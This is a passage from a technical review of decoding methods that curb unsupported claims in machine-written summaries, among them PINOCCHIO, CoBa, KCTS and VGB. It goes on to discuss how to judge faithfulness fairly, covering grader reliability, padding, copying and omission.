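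In *From Tokens to Steps* (2026), a small model drafts several versions of each reasoning step. The method accepts a step only if the small model is confident in it and the model's attention links it to the input or to earlier accepted steps. A larger model rewrites the steps that fail. A summarizer could similarly run a test that takes little compute on every phrase and use MiniTruePrefixes only on those that fail, but it would have to hold back each phrase until the test was complete.

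## Blocking words, going back and searching ahead

The logit penalty only makes a badly scored word less likely. Three earlier methods intervene more strongly. PINOCCHIO (2022) forbids the word, CoBa (2023) deletes words already written, and KCTS (2023) tries out many continuations before choosing each word. Those studies used generators that are now old, such as BART and Flan-T5, so the reported scores are mainly of historical interest, but methods from 2025 and 2026 use the same ideas.

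### PINOCCHIO: a set of forbidden paths

In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop summarizers from guessing details missing from the source. In one example, an article reports that a footballer called Graham has joined Cheltenham Town but doesn't give his first name or position. BART called him "midfielder Scott Graham", but he was a striker called Brian. In a sample of 43 summaries of such signings, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position, so BART had learned to supply both.

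PINOCCHIO is beam search with a set of prefixes that the search may not use. At each step:

1. Extend every beam by every possible token, leave out the forbidden prefixes, and take the most probable results, twice as many as there are beams.
2. Test each of these candidates and forbid the ones that fail.
3. If any pass, keep the most probable as the new beams.
4. If none pass, forbid the current beams, remove the last token from each, and try again.

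After a set number of such retreats, the search stops and returns no summary. PINOCCHIO also withholds a finished summary if the search retreated several times (more than two, for example) and the generator's predictions were very uncertain during writing.

The test doesn't use an entailment model. It has eight checks, and a token needs to pass only one:

- Two checks concern confidence. A token passes if it is one of the generator's top two choices and entropy is below a threshold. It also passes if at least half of the ten most probable tokens, ignoring very common words, appear in the parts of the source that the generator is attending to most.
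- Four checks compare the token with the five source passages that receive the most attention. It passes if the top passage contains it, if three of the five do, if the passages containing it have over a third of the five's total attention, or if its meaning is close to that of a word in them.
- Two checks let through common words, such as "the", and words that another language model, RoBERTa, ranks among its five best guesses.

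King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after looking at about 20 examples from each dataset, and switched off one check for each.

In the Halden example, the false word "killed" would probably pass. The entropy after "Four passengers were" is 1.03, just above the threshold of 1.0 for XSum. But the report contains "killed", so the word passes if the generator attends mostly to "none was killed".

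Human raters scored the summaries for consistency from 1 to 5. The second dataset consists of short descriptions of scientific concepts, based on research papers. The counts of fully consistent summaries follow from the published percentages:

| | BART | PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|
| XSum: summaries produced | 282 | 211 |
| XSum: fully consistent | 81 (28.7%) | 89 (42.2%) |
| Scientific concepts: summaries produced | 268 | 207 |
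| Scientific concepts: fully consistent | 56 (20.9%) | 82 (39.6%) |

The percentages rise partly because PINOCCHIO skipped about a quarter of the cases, which were harder than average. On the XSum articles it skipped, BART's consistency was 0.44 points below its usual level. But the number of fully consistent summaries also rose, so the method must have improved some summaries. Fluency fell slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65 on XSum.

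Going back contributed little to PINOCCHIO's improvement. The XSum summaries it completed needed an average of 0.15 retreats each, so at least 84% needed none. Most of the improvement probably came from blocking words and skipping hard cases.

Blocking fails when the generator has no good alternative. When an XSum article calls someone "Mr" or "Ms", a human-written summary that mentions that person always gives a first name, so BART always guesses one. The checks often rejected the guess, but BART could offer only other first names, so King and colleagues had the program replace a rejected name with "Mr" or "Ms". They also found that settings that worked for BART didn't carry over to another summarizer, PEGASUS.

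### CoBa: deleting words until one passes

The problem sometimes starts with a word before the one that triggers an alarm. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, give the example of a text by someone who lives with a dog. If the generator writes "I live in", it has to name a place next, and the text doesn't mention one. Their method, CoBa, deletes "in" and continues with "with my dog".

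CoBa flags a token if the generator gives it a probability below a threshold, which was 0.2 for Flan-T5. A stricter version, CoBa-d, also flags a token if its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) is far from the embeddings of all source tokens.

Liu and colleagues based these tests on the hallucinations that annotators had marked for Maynez and colleagues. The first token of a hallucination had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside hallucinations. The first token was also the furthest from the source on average. However, the probabilities varied widely, and Flan-T5 computed them for summaries that other models had written, so some may be low only because Flan-T5 would have worded the summary differently.

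When a token fails, CoBa tries another in its place. If no token passes, it deletes the previous one too, and keeps a record of what it has ruled out after each prefix. Suppose that after "Two trains collided near Halden" the generator prefers "at" (0.45) to "on" (0.30), and goes on to write "at a speed of". The report doesn't give a speed, so many numbers share the probability. With invented figures, CoBa would proceed as follows:

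| Text after "Halden" | Best remaining next word | Its probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| at a speed of | 60 | 0.12 | delete "of" |
| at a speed | that | 0.05 | delete "speed" |
| at a | junction | 0.15 | delete "a" |
| at | about | 0.14 | delete "at" |
| (nothing) | on | 0.30 | keep "on" |

The summary can now continue "on Monday". The alarm came four tokens after "at". The word "at" wasn't itself an error, since "at the start of the week" would have been faithful, but it had a low prefix value because the generator was unlikely to finish the sentence that way.

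CoBa can find such a mistake only if the generator gives a low probability to a word that follows it. After "Four passengers were killed", the generator gives "when" a probability of 0.9, so CoBa raises no alarm. The word "killed" also passes both tests, because its probability is 0.3 and the report contains it.

To prevent endless searching, CoBa allows ten steps for each token of the maximum summary length, and deletions count as steps. With a maximum of 200 tokens, the limit is 2,000 steps. If CoBa reaches the limit, it writes the summary by greedy decoding with no checks. This happened in under 3% of cases at moderate thresholds.

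Liu and colleagues compared CoBa with lookahead, using Flan-T5 and three news datasets. The AlignScore results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| | Newsroom | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
| CoBa | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.869 |
| CoBa-d | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Lookahead at every token | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.874 |

CoBa-d scored highest on all three, and CoBa was more than ten times faster than lookahead. Lookahead did better on BS-Fact, the measure it uses to choose words. The gains were much smaller with LLaMA, which made fewer errors to begin with. CoBa-d raised LLaMA's score on XSum only from 0.798 to 0.805.

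With top-p sampling, CoBa raised Flan-T5's XSum score from 0.545 to 0.730, but greedy decoding alone scored 0.723. Rejecting every token with a probability below 0.2 removes most of the randomness from sampling, which may explain most of the gain.

### KCTS: searching before each word

PINOCCHIO and CoBa go back after something has gone wrong. KCTS, from Choi and colleagues, explores possible continuations before it commits to a word. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible continuation of the summary. For every word, the program runs 50 simulations, each with four steps:

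1. **Selection.** Starting from the current prefix, move to the next token with the highest priority, and repeat until reaching a token that has no continuations in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** Add the generator's 50 most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. **Scoring.** Have a classifier score the partial text. Standard tree search would complete the text first, but KCTS skips this because it is slow and gives noisy results.
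4. **Backing up.** Include the new score in the average for every token on the path.

The program then writes the token with the most visits and starts again from there. A token's priority is

$$Q + cP\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is its average score so far, $P$ the generator's probability for it, $n$ its number of visits and $N$ the number of visits to the prefix before it. The constant $c$, which was 3, controls how much the search favors words it has rarely tried.

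Suppose the classifier scores "injured" at 0.95, "killed" at 0.10 and "left" at 0.45. The first three simulations choose "injured". The prefix has then had four visits, including the one that added these branches, so "injured" has a priority of 0.95 + 3 × 0.5 × 2/4 = 1.70. "Killed" has not been tried, so its priority is 3 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.80. The fourth simulation therefore tries "killed", which scores 0.10. If later scores on each branch stay the same, "injured" receives ten of the first 14 simulations, and the other two words receive two each.

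### Better labels or more search?

Choi and colleagues tested two of the labelling schemes compared earlier, FUDGE's and their own, with and without tree search. Without search, the program simply multiplies each word's probability by its score. The results on CNN/DM, measured by an automatic consistency metric called MFMA, were:

| Training labels | Simple reweighting | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
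| Final label on randomly cut text | 71.35 (FUDGE) | 71.28 |
| Label switches at the first error | 85.11 | 85.36 (KCTS) |

The unguided generator, Flan-T5 XL, scored 64.55, and NADO scored 72.01. Better labels added about 14 points with either method, while search made almost no difference. Search is also expensive. It runs the generator 50 times for each word, whereas reweighting runs it once. (Both run the classifier about 50 times.)

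Search performs better on other measures. On UniEval, another automatic evaluator, it raised summary consistency from 90.61 to 94.28 with the randomly cut labels, but lowered it from 96.64 to 96.03 with the first-error labels. Search may therefore help compensate for a poorly trained classifier.

In a second task, the generator had to reply in a conversation using a supplied piece of knowledge. With first-error labels, search raised UniEval's score for groundedness (how well the knowledge supports the reply) from 87.86 to 91.78, but the naturalness score fell from 70.27 to 62.32.

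Human ratings show a smaller difference than MFMA does. Three people, two of them authors of the study, rated 50 summaries for groundedness on a three-point scale. Unguided summaries averaged 2.60, FUDGE 2.90 and KCTS 2.97. The raters didn't see summaries produced using first-error labels with simple reweighting, so their scores can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the search.

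### Guiding only the first few words

For the conversation task, Choi and colleagues also tried guiding only the start of each reply and letting the generator finish by ordinary sampling. Replies could be up to 32 tokens long:

| Tokens guided | None | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 75.70 | 85.87 | 86.41 | 89.99 | 91.78 |

Guiding just five tokens gave 63% of the full improvement. Choi and colleagues conclude that a well-grounded opening leads the generator to write a better-grounded reply, which would also mean that guidance needs much less computation.

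The result may not carry over to summaries. In a conversation, the first few words can determine whether the reply uses the supplied knowledge. For example, when asked about cardigans, the unguided model said only that it loved them. A summary is about its source from the start, and an error in its third sentence may have little to do with its first five words.

### Newer methods

Several recent methods rewrite a short stretch of text instead of a single word. CoBa misses errors that the generator makes confidently. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) addresses this by comparing the generator with a model that has broader knowledge. If the second model gives a block of new tokens a much lower probability than the generator does, the method rebuilds that block with a small tree search. This improved Llama 2 7B's results on factual questions, but the method doesn't check whether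 a source supports the text. *Token-Guard* (2026) also scores tokens as the generator writes them, then groups them into segments and rewrites part of a weak segment.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a method for image descriptions. When the name of an object fails a check, the method goes back to just before the name and blocks both it and its synonyms. Blocking synonyms would also help with summaries, because a program that blocks only "killed" could still write "left dead".

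*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to answer questions from retrieved documents. Unlike KCTS, it completes each answer before an NLI model scores it. Adding search to a standard system cut the rate of contradictions from 15% to 6%. The same NLI model both guided the search and measured the contradictions, so part of this drop may only reflect the search favoring answers which that model scores well. But the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, a measure that doesn't depend on the NLI model, also rose from 25.8% to 31.2%. In the full system, raising the number of simulations from 24 to 64 brought almost no gain.

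The most thorough analysis of going back is by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. They show that small scoring errors can build up when a program only reweights the next word. Their algorithm, VGB, can also remove the last word at any step. The chance of adding a word is proportional to the generator's probability times the score of the new prefix, and the chance of going back is proportional to the score of the current prefix. (Half the time, it does neither.)

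Going back helps when the score drops one word late. Suppose the scorer gives "Four passengers were killed" 0.8 but gives both "killed when" and "killed near" 0.10. Simple reweighting treats the two continuations alike and writes one of them. In VGB, going back has a weight of 0.8 and going forward has a total weight of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10, so when the program next moves, it has an 89% chance of deleting "killed".

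Rohatgi and colleagues proved that VGB can come as close as desired to the ideal distribution even with imperfect scores, provided the scores stay within a constant factor of the true prefix values and the program can check finished texts exactly. No one can yet do that exact check for faithfulness. VGB is also slow. Even with perfect scores, the averaging rule makes it equally likely to go forward or back, so it takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the length, or about 3,600 for a 60-token summary. The experiments used brackets, Python test cases and artificial problems, not summaries.

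### Wrong alarms, late alarms and dead ends

The methods differ most when the score is misleading or the generator has nothing good to write:

| Method | Wrong alarm on a good word | Alarm a few words late | No good continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | lowers its probability | can't remove earlier words | writes the best-ranked candidate |
| PINOCCHIO | forbids it | goes back, up to a limit | returns no summary |
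| CoBa | forbids it | goes back as far as needed | reverts to greedy decoding |
| KCTS | visits it less often | may notice before choosing | writes the most visited word |
| VGB | makes it less likely, but can return to it | probably goes back | keeps moving back and forth |

False alarms do the most harm in PINOCCHIO and CoBa, because both forbid a word even if it only just fails. PINOCCHIO reduces this risk by requiring a word to fail all its checks, but that also lets more errors through. Harary and colleagues chose a penalty rather than a ban, partly so that the checker wouldn't fully override the generator. Given their checker's rate of false alarms, banning every flagged word would often rule out good wording.

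Going back handles late alarms better, but only if the program hasn't yet shown the text to a reader. KCTS avoids that problem by looking ahead, but it can't remove a word once it has written it, so the bad score has to appear within the part of the tree it explores.

When there is no good continuation, returning nothing is the safest choice, but it can leave many inputs without a summary. PINOCCHIO produced no summary for 26% of articles in the full XSum test set and for 60% of one set of scientific concepts. CoBa always produces a summary, but when it runs out of steps, it returns unchecked text without warning the reader.

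## Judging whether the finished summaries are better

Choosing text by its score on a metric nearly always raises that score, whether or not the summaries become more faithful. Wan and colleagues measured this on XSum by generating ten candidate summaries per article with beam search and picking one by an automatic metric. Besides DAE, they used FactCC, a classifier trained to recognize inconsistent summaries, and QuestEval, which generates questions about the texts and compares the answers.

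| Summary chosen by | FactCC | DAE error rate (lower is better) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 |
| Weighted combination | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |

Choosing by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but didn't change the other two scores. Choosing by a weighted combination of metrics, which Wan and colleagues fitted to human judgements, improved all three. But the combination includes these same three metrics, along with BS-Fact, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the summaries are better.

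Human raters found that the combination raised the share of summaries without errors by 6 points, much less than the 17-point rise in its FactCC score. Lookahead raised the share by 13 points, but its FactCC score of 23.38 was almost the same as that of ordinary beam search. Choosing between the two methods by FactCC would therefore have meant rejecting the one that raters found better.

FactCC's correlation with human judgements is only 0.07 on XSum summaries, compared with 0.36 on CNN/DM. If the relationship is roughly linear, raising FactCC by one standard deviation on XSum raises human-judged quality by 0.07 standard deviations. The FactCC gain in the table is about 0.45 standard deviations, so we would expect quality to improve by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

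### One model guides and another grades

Harary and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem, because MiniTruePrefixes guides the generator and a separate 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model grades the result. But two models can share a weakness. Let $s$ be the true share of supported sentences, $a$ the share of supported sentences that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of unsupported ones that it accepts. The measured score is then

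$$m = a s + b(1 - s)$$

If guidance changes $s$ but not $a$ or $b$, the measured gain is $(a - b)$ times the true gain. This factor equals twice the grader's balanced accuracy minus one, so at 79% balanced accuracy, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 5.8. Grading mistakes therefore make a real gain look smaller even when their rates are the same for both sets of summaries.

Guidance could change $b$, the share of unsupported sentences that the grader accepts. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of supported sentences and 32% of unsupported ones, and 60% of a generator's sentences are supported. The measured score would be 66.8. Llama 1B scored about that on XSum without guidance, and 74.8 with it. The increase could mean that the true share of supported sentences rose from 60% to 74%, or that it stayed at 60% and the grader now accepts 52% of unsupported sentences.

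Guidance could have this effect if the checker and the grader both tend to accept false statements that reuse the source's words. A third of the missed errors in Harary and colleagues' sample came from misleading surface wording. If the checker removes errors that use new words but misses ones like "Four passengers were killed", the remaining errors will be harder for a grader with the same weakness to detect.

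Harary and colleagues also tuned the penalty threshold on MiniCheck scores. This probably matters little, since they chose one of ten settings using separate articles and rejected the highest-scoring one because it lowered ROUGE-L.

GPT-4.1 is useful as a second grader because it works differently, listing a summary's errors and then rating the whole summary. Its ratings for Llama 1B also rose clearly with guidance, so the MiniCheck gain is probably at least partly real. But GPT-4.1 is not fully independent of the checker, because OpenAI models marked or planted the errors in the checker's prefix training data. The checker may therefore have learned to flag the same kinds of errors that GPT-4.1 does.

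### How reliable the graders are

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested many graders against human labels, including the MiniCheck model that Harary and colleagues used. These are balanced accuracies for judging a whole summary at once:

| Grader | AggreFact (older summarizers) | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher, 11B | 77.6 | 61.6 | 53.3 |
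| MiniCheck, 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

FaithBench contains summaries by ten language models from 2024 or earlier. It uses articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, and TrueTeacher was one of those detectors, so the low scores are partly a result of how the articles were selected. Still, the MiniCheck model performs close to chance on these summaries. By the formula above, the gain it measured would be only about a ninth of the real gain.

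Tamber and colleagues got much better results with FaithJudge, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article with their human-marked errors. This raised o3-mini-high's score on FaithBench to 84.0. FaithJudge requires people to annotate summaries of every test article, but it would suit a study that compares many decoding methods on one fixed set of articles.

Text that has nothing to do with faithfulness can also raise some graders' scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. Several graders, including a smaller MiniCheck model, then scored the summaries 0.1 to 0.15 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting real errors raised scores by about as much. In one example they selected, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005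 to 0.49.

This trick largely failed on GPT-4o-mini, but the model sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims, it scored a true but unsupported summary above one that the article supported in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. Such a judge may be too lenient about true additions like "Jean-Claude", which prefix checking counts as errors.

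Judges also differ in strictness. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of hotel descriptions and reviews, found that language-model judges systematically marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model. When Tamber and colleagues had three judges assess the same 511 responses from o3-mini-high, the judges marked 64, 29 and 94 of them as hallucinated. Yet all three ranked o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.0 Flash ahead of Llama 4 Maverick. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing two methods even if its estimate of the error rate is poor.

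Graders may do worse outside news. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, the best entailment score correlated only 0.304 with human faithfulness ratings. Entailment scores correlated least with the ratings for unsupported claims, which a prefix checker is meant to prevent. The study compared only 51 pairs of texts, so these correlations are imprecise.

A summary with one unsupported sentence is unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that human annotators often approve a summary if most of it is right. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. In two benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst verdict, whichever model gave the verdicts. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

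Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A grader that agrees well with whole-summary labels may therefore have learned to accept unfaithful sentences, so human raters should judge one sentence at a time.

### Overlap with human-written summaries

ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a human-written reference, so it is a poor guide when that reference is unfaithful. Wan and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues' finding that over 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain hallucinations.

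In an example from Harary and colleagues, an article reports an attack on two men on Linn Road. The reference summary adds that it happened in Larne, County Antrim, and that a gang attacked them with baseball bats and a hatchet, but none of these details are in the article. A generator that guessed that a hatchet was used would get a higher ROUGE-L score, while the guided summary, which mentions only the attack, the hospital and the police appeal, loses points for leaving these details out.

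A lower ROUGE-L score doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is less informative. Wan and colleagues' annotators judged the lookahead summaries the most informative on both datasets, even though these scored lower on ROUGE-L than the beam search summaries.

### Copying, omission and padding

The easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy a sentence from the source. A summary that says only "Two trains collided near Halden on Monday" would get a perfect faithfulness score, even though it leaves out the injuries the source reports.

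Lookahead made XSum summaries 7% less abstractive, meaning closer to the source's wording, and raised the share without errors by 30%. The two percentages measure different things, so the fourfold ratio of gain to loss that Wan and colleagues point out means little. A more informative test would make an ordinary generator copy as often as lookahead does, then compare their faithfulness. Wan and colleagues came close to this by adding abstractiveness to the lookahead score, with a weight of 25%. This recovered some of the abstractiveness but slightly reduced faithfulness.

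Harary and colleagues didn't measure copying. In one of their examples, an article says the British rowing eight "now prepare for the World Championships". The guided summary keeps that wording almost exactly, while the unguided one says the team will compete in the "2024 World Championships", a year the article doesn't give. Copying prevented an error here, but one example can't show how much of the overall gain came from copying.

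Omission needs a measure that starts from the source. Annotators could list the facts that a good summary should contain, and the measure would be

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed facts that the summary conveys}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

For the Halden report, the list might be the collision, the four injuries, the absence of deaths and the operator's explanation. The copied sentence covers one of these four facts. An entailment model could automate the second step, with the summary as the premise and each fact as the hypothesis, though it would make mistakes here too. Rating informativeness would be simpler. Harary and colleagues used neither method, and their ROUGE-L scores give only indirect evidence about omission.

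The opposite problem is padding. Harary and colleagues' faithfulness score is the share of sentences that are supported, so adding a correct sentence raises it without removing an error. In their example about the footballer Pidgeley, the unguided summary is a single sentence with an error, so it should score 0. The guided summary has three sentences, and the last, about Forest Green's league position, is correct, so it should score at least 33, although the other two contain doubtful details. Reporting summary lengths and the share of summaries with no unsupported sentence would show whether padding often raises the score.

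### A fair test

A method that uses extra computation should compete with other ways of spending it. One is a larger generator, which Harary and colleagues included by comparing the guided 3B model with the plain 8B one. Another is to write several summaries and keep the one that the checker scores highest. If $r$ is the checker's size divided by the generator's, and the checker scores $M$ candidates per token, then the computation for one guided summary would pay for

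$$n = \frac{1 + M r}{1 + r}$$

finished summaries, each written and checked once. (This leaves out reading the source, which both methods need to do only once.) With six candidates per token, $n$ is about 3.5 for a 1B generator, 2.5 for 3B and 1.7 for 8B. Choosing among finished summaries is thus a serious rival for the smallest generator, but at 8B the same budget doesn't even pay for two.

Wan and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison matters. Choosing among finished XSum summaries by BS-Fact took 0.77 seconds per summary, compared with 3.00 seconds for lookahead with the same metric, and achieved 70% of lookahead's reduction in the DAE error rate.

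A fair test also needs people to rate enough summaries. Wan and colleagues rated 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of faithful summaries, a study needs about 900 summaries per method, or fewer if both methods summarize the same articles.

Finally, the test should count wrong alarms while the generator is writing. Annotators could inspect a sample of the words that the checker penalized and decide whether each prefix was really unsupported. They could also count the summaries that were faithful without guidance and unfaithful with it, since an average gain can hide that damage. Harary and colleagues' study covers part of this list:

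| Part of a fair test | In the PrefixNLI study? |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a larger generator | yes, up to 8B |
| Equal computation | partly: similar running times for guided 3B and plain 8B |
| Best of several finished summaries | no |
| A second automatic grader | yes, GPT-4.1 |
| Human ratings of the summaries | no |
| Wrong alarms | on test prefixes, but not during decoding |
| Copying and omission | no direct measure |

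### How often current models make unsupported claims

Guidance can help only where the generator makes errors. Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to count summaries with hallucinations, including a few invalid responses:

| Generator | RAGTruth articles | FaithBench articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 150 (13%) | 32 of 72 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 150 (9%) | 32 of 72 (44%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 150 (10%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
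| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 150 (9%) | 18 of 72 (25%) |

These rates are higher than normal use would produce, because both sets favor difficult articles. But FaithJudge tends to miss hallucinations, and it accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose worst flaw was a true but unsupported addition. The rates would be higher under the strict standard of prefix checking.

Vectara publishes a leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Soon after Gemini 3 Pro's release, it reported that 13.6% of the model's summaries contained hallucinations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were also above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives Vectara's March 2026 figures as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vectara grades the summaries with its own commercial detector,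 so the exact rates are uncertain. Newer models have also appeared since.

Strong models evidently still make enough errors for a checker to be useful, but the gains that Harary and colleagues measured on generators of 1B to 8B parameters may not carry over to stronger models. Suppose guidance repairs a quarter of unfaithful summaries. If 500 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, it repairs 125, and it would have to introduce errors into 125 of the 500 faithful ones (25%) to cancel that benefit. If only 100 are unfaithful, it repairs 25, and introducing errors into 25 of the 900 faithful ones (2.8%) would cancel the benefit.

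The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, as the graders' low scores on FaithBench suggest. Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles, but Harary and colleagues trained their checker on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. A checker for a current large model would probably need to be trained on longer sources and on that model's own mistakes.
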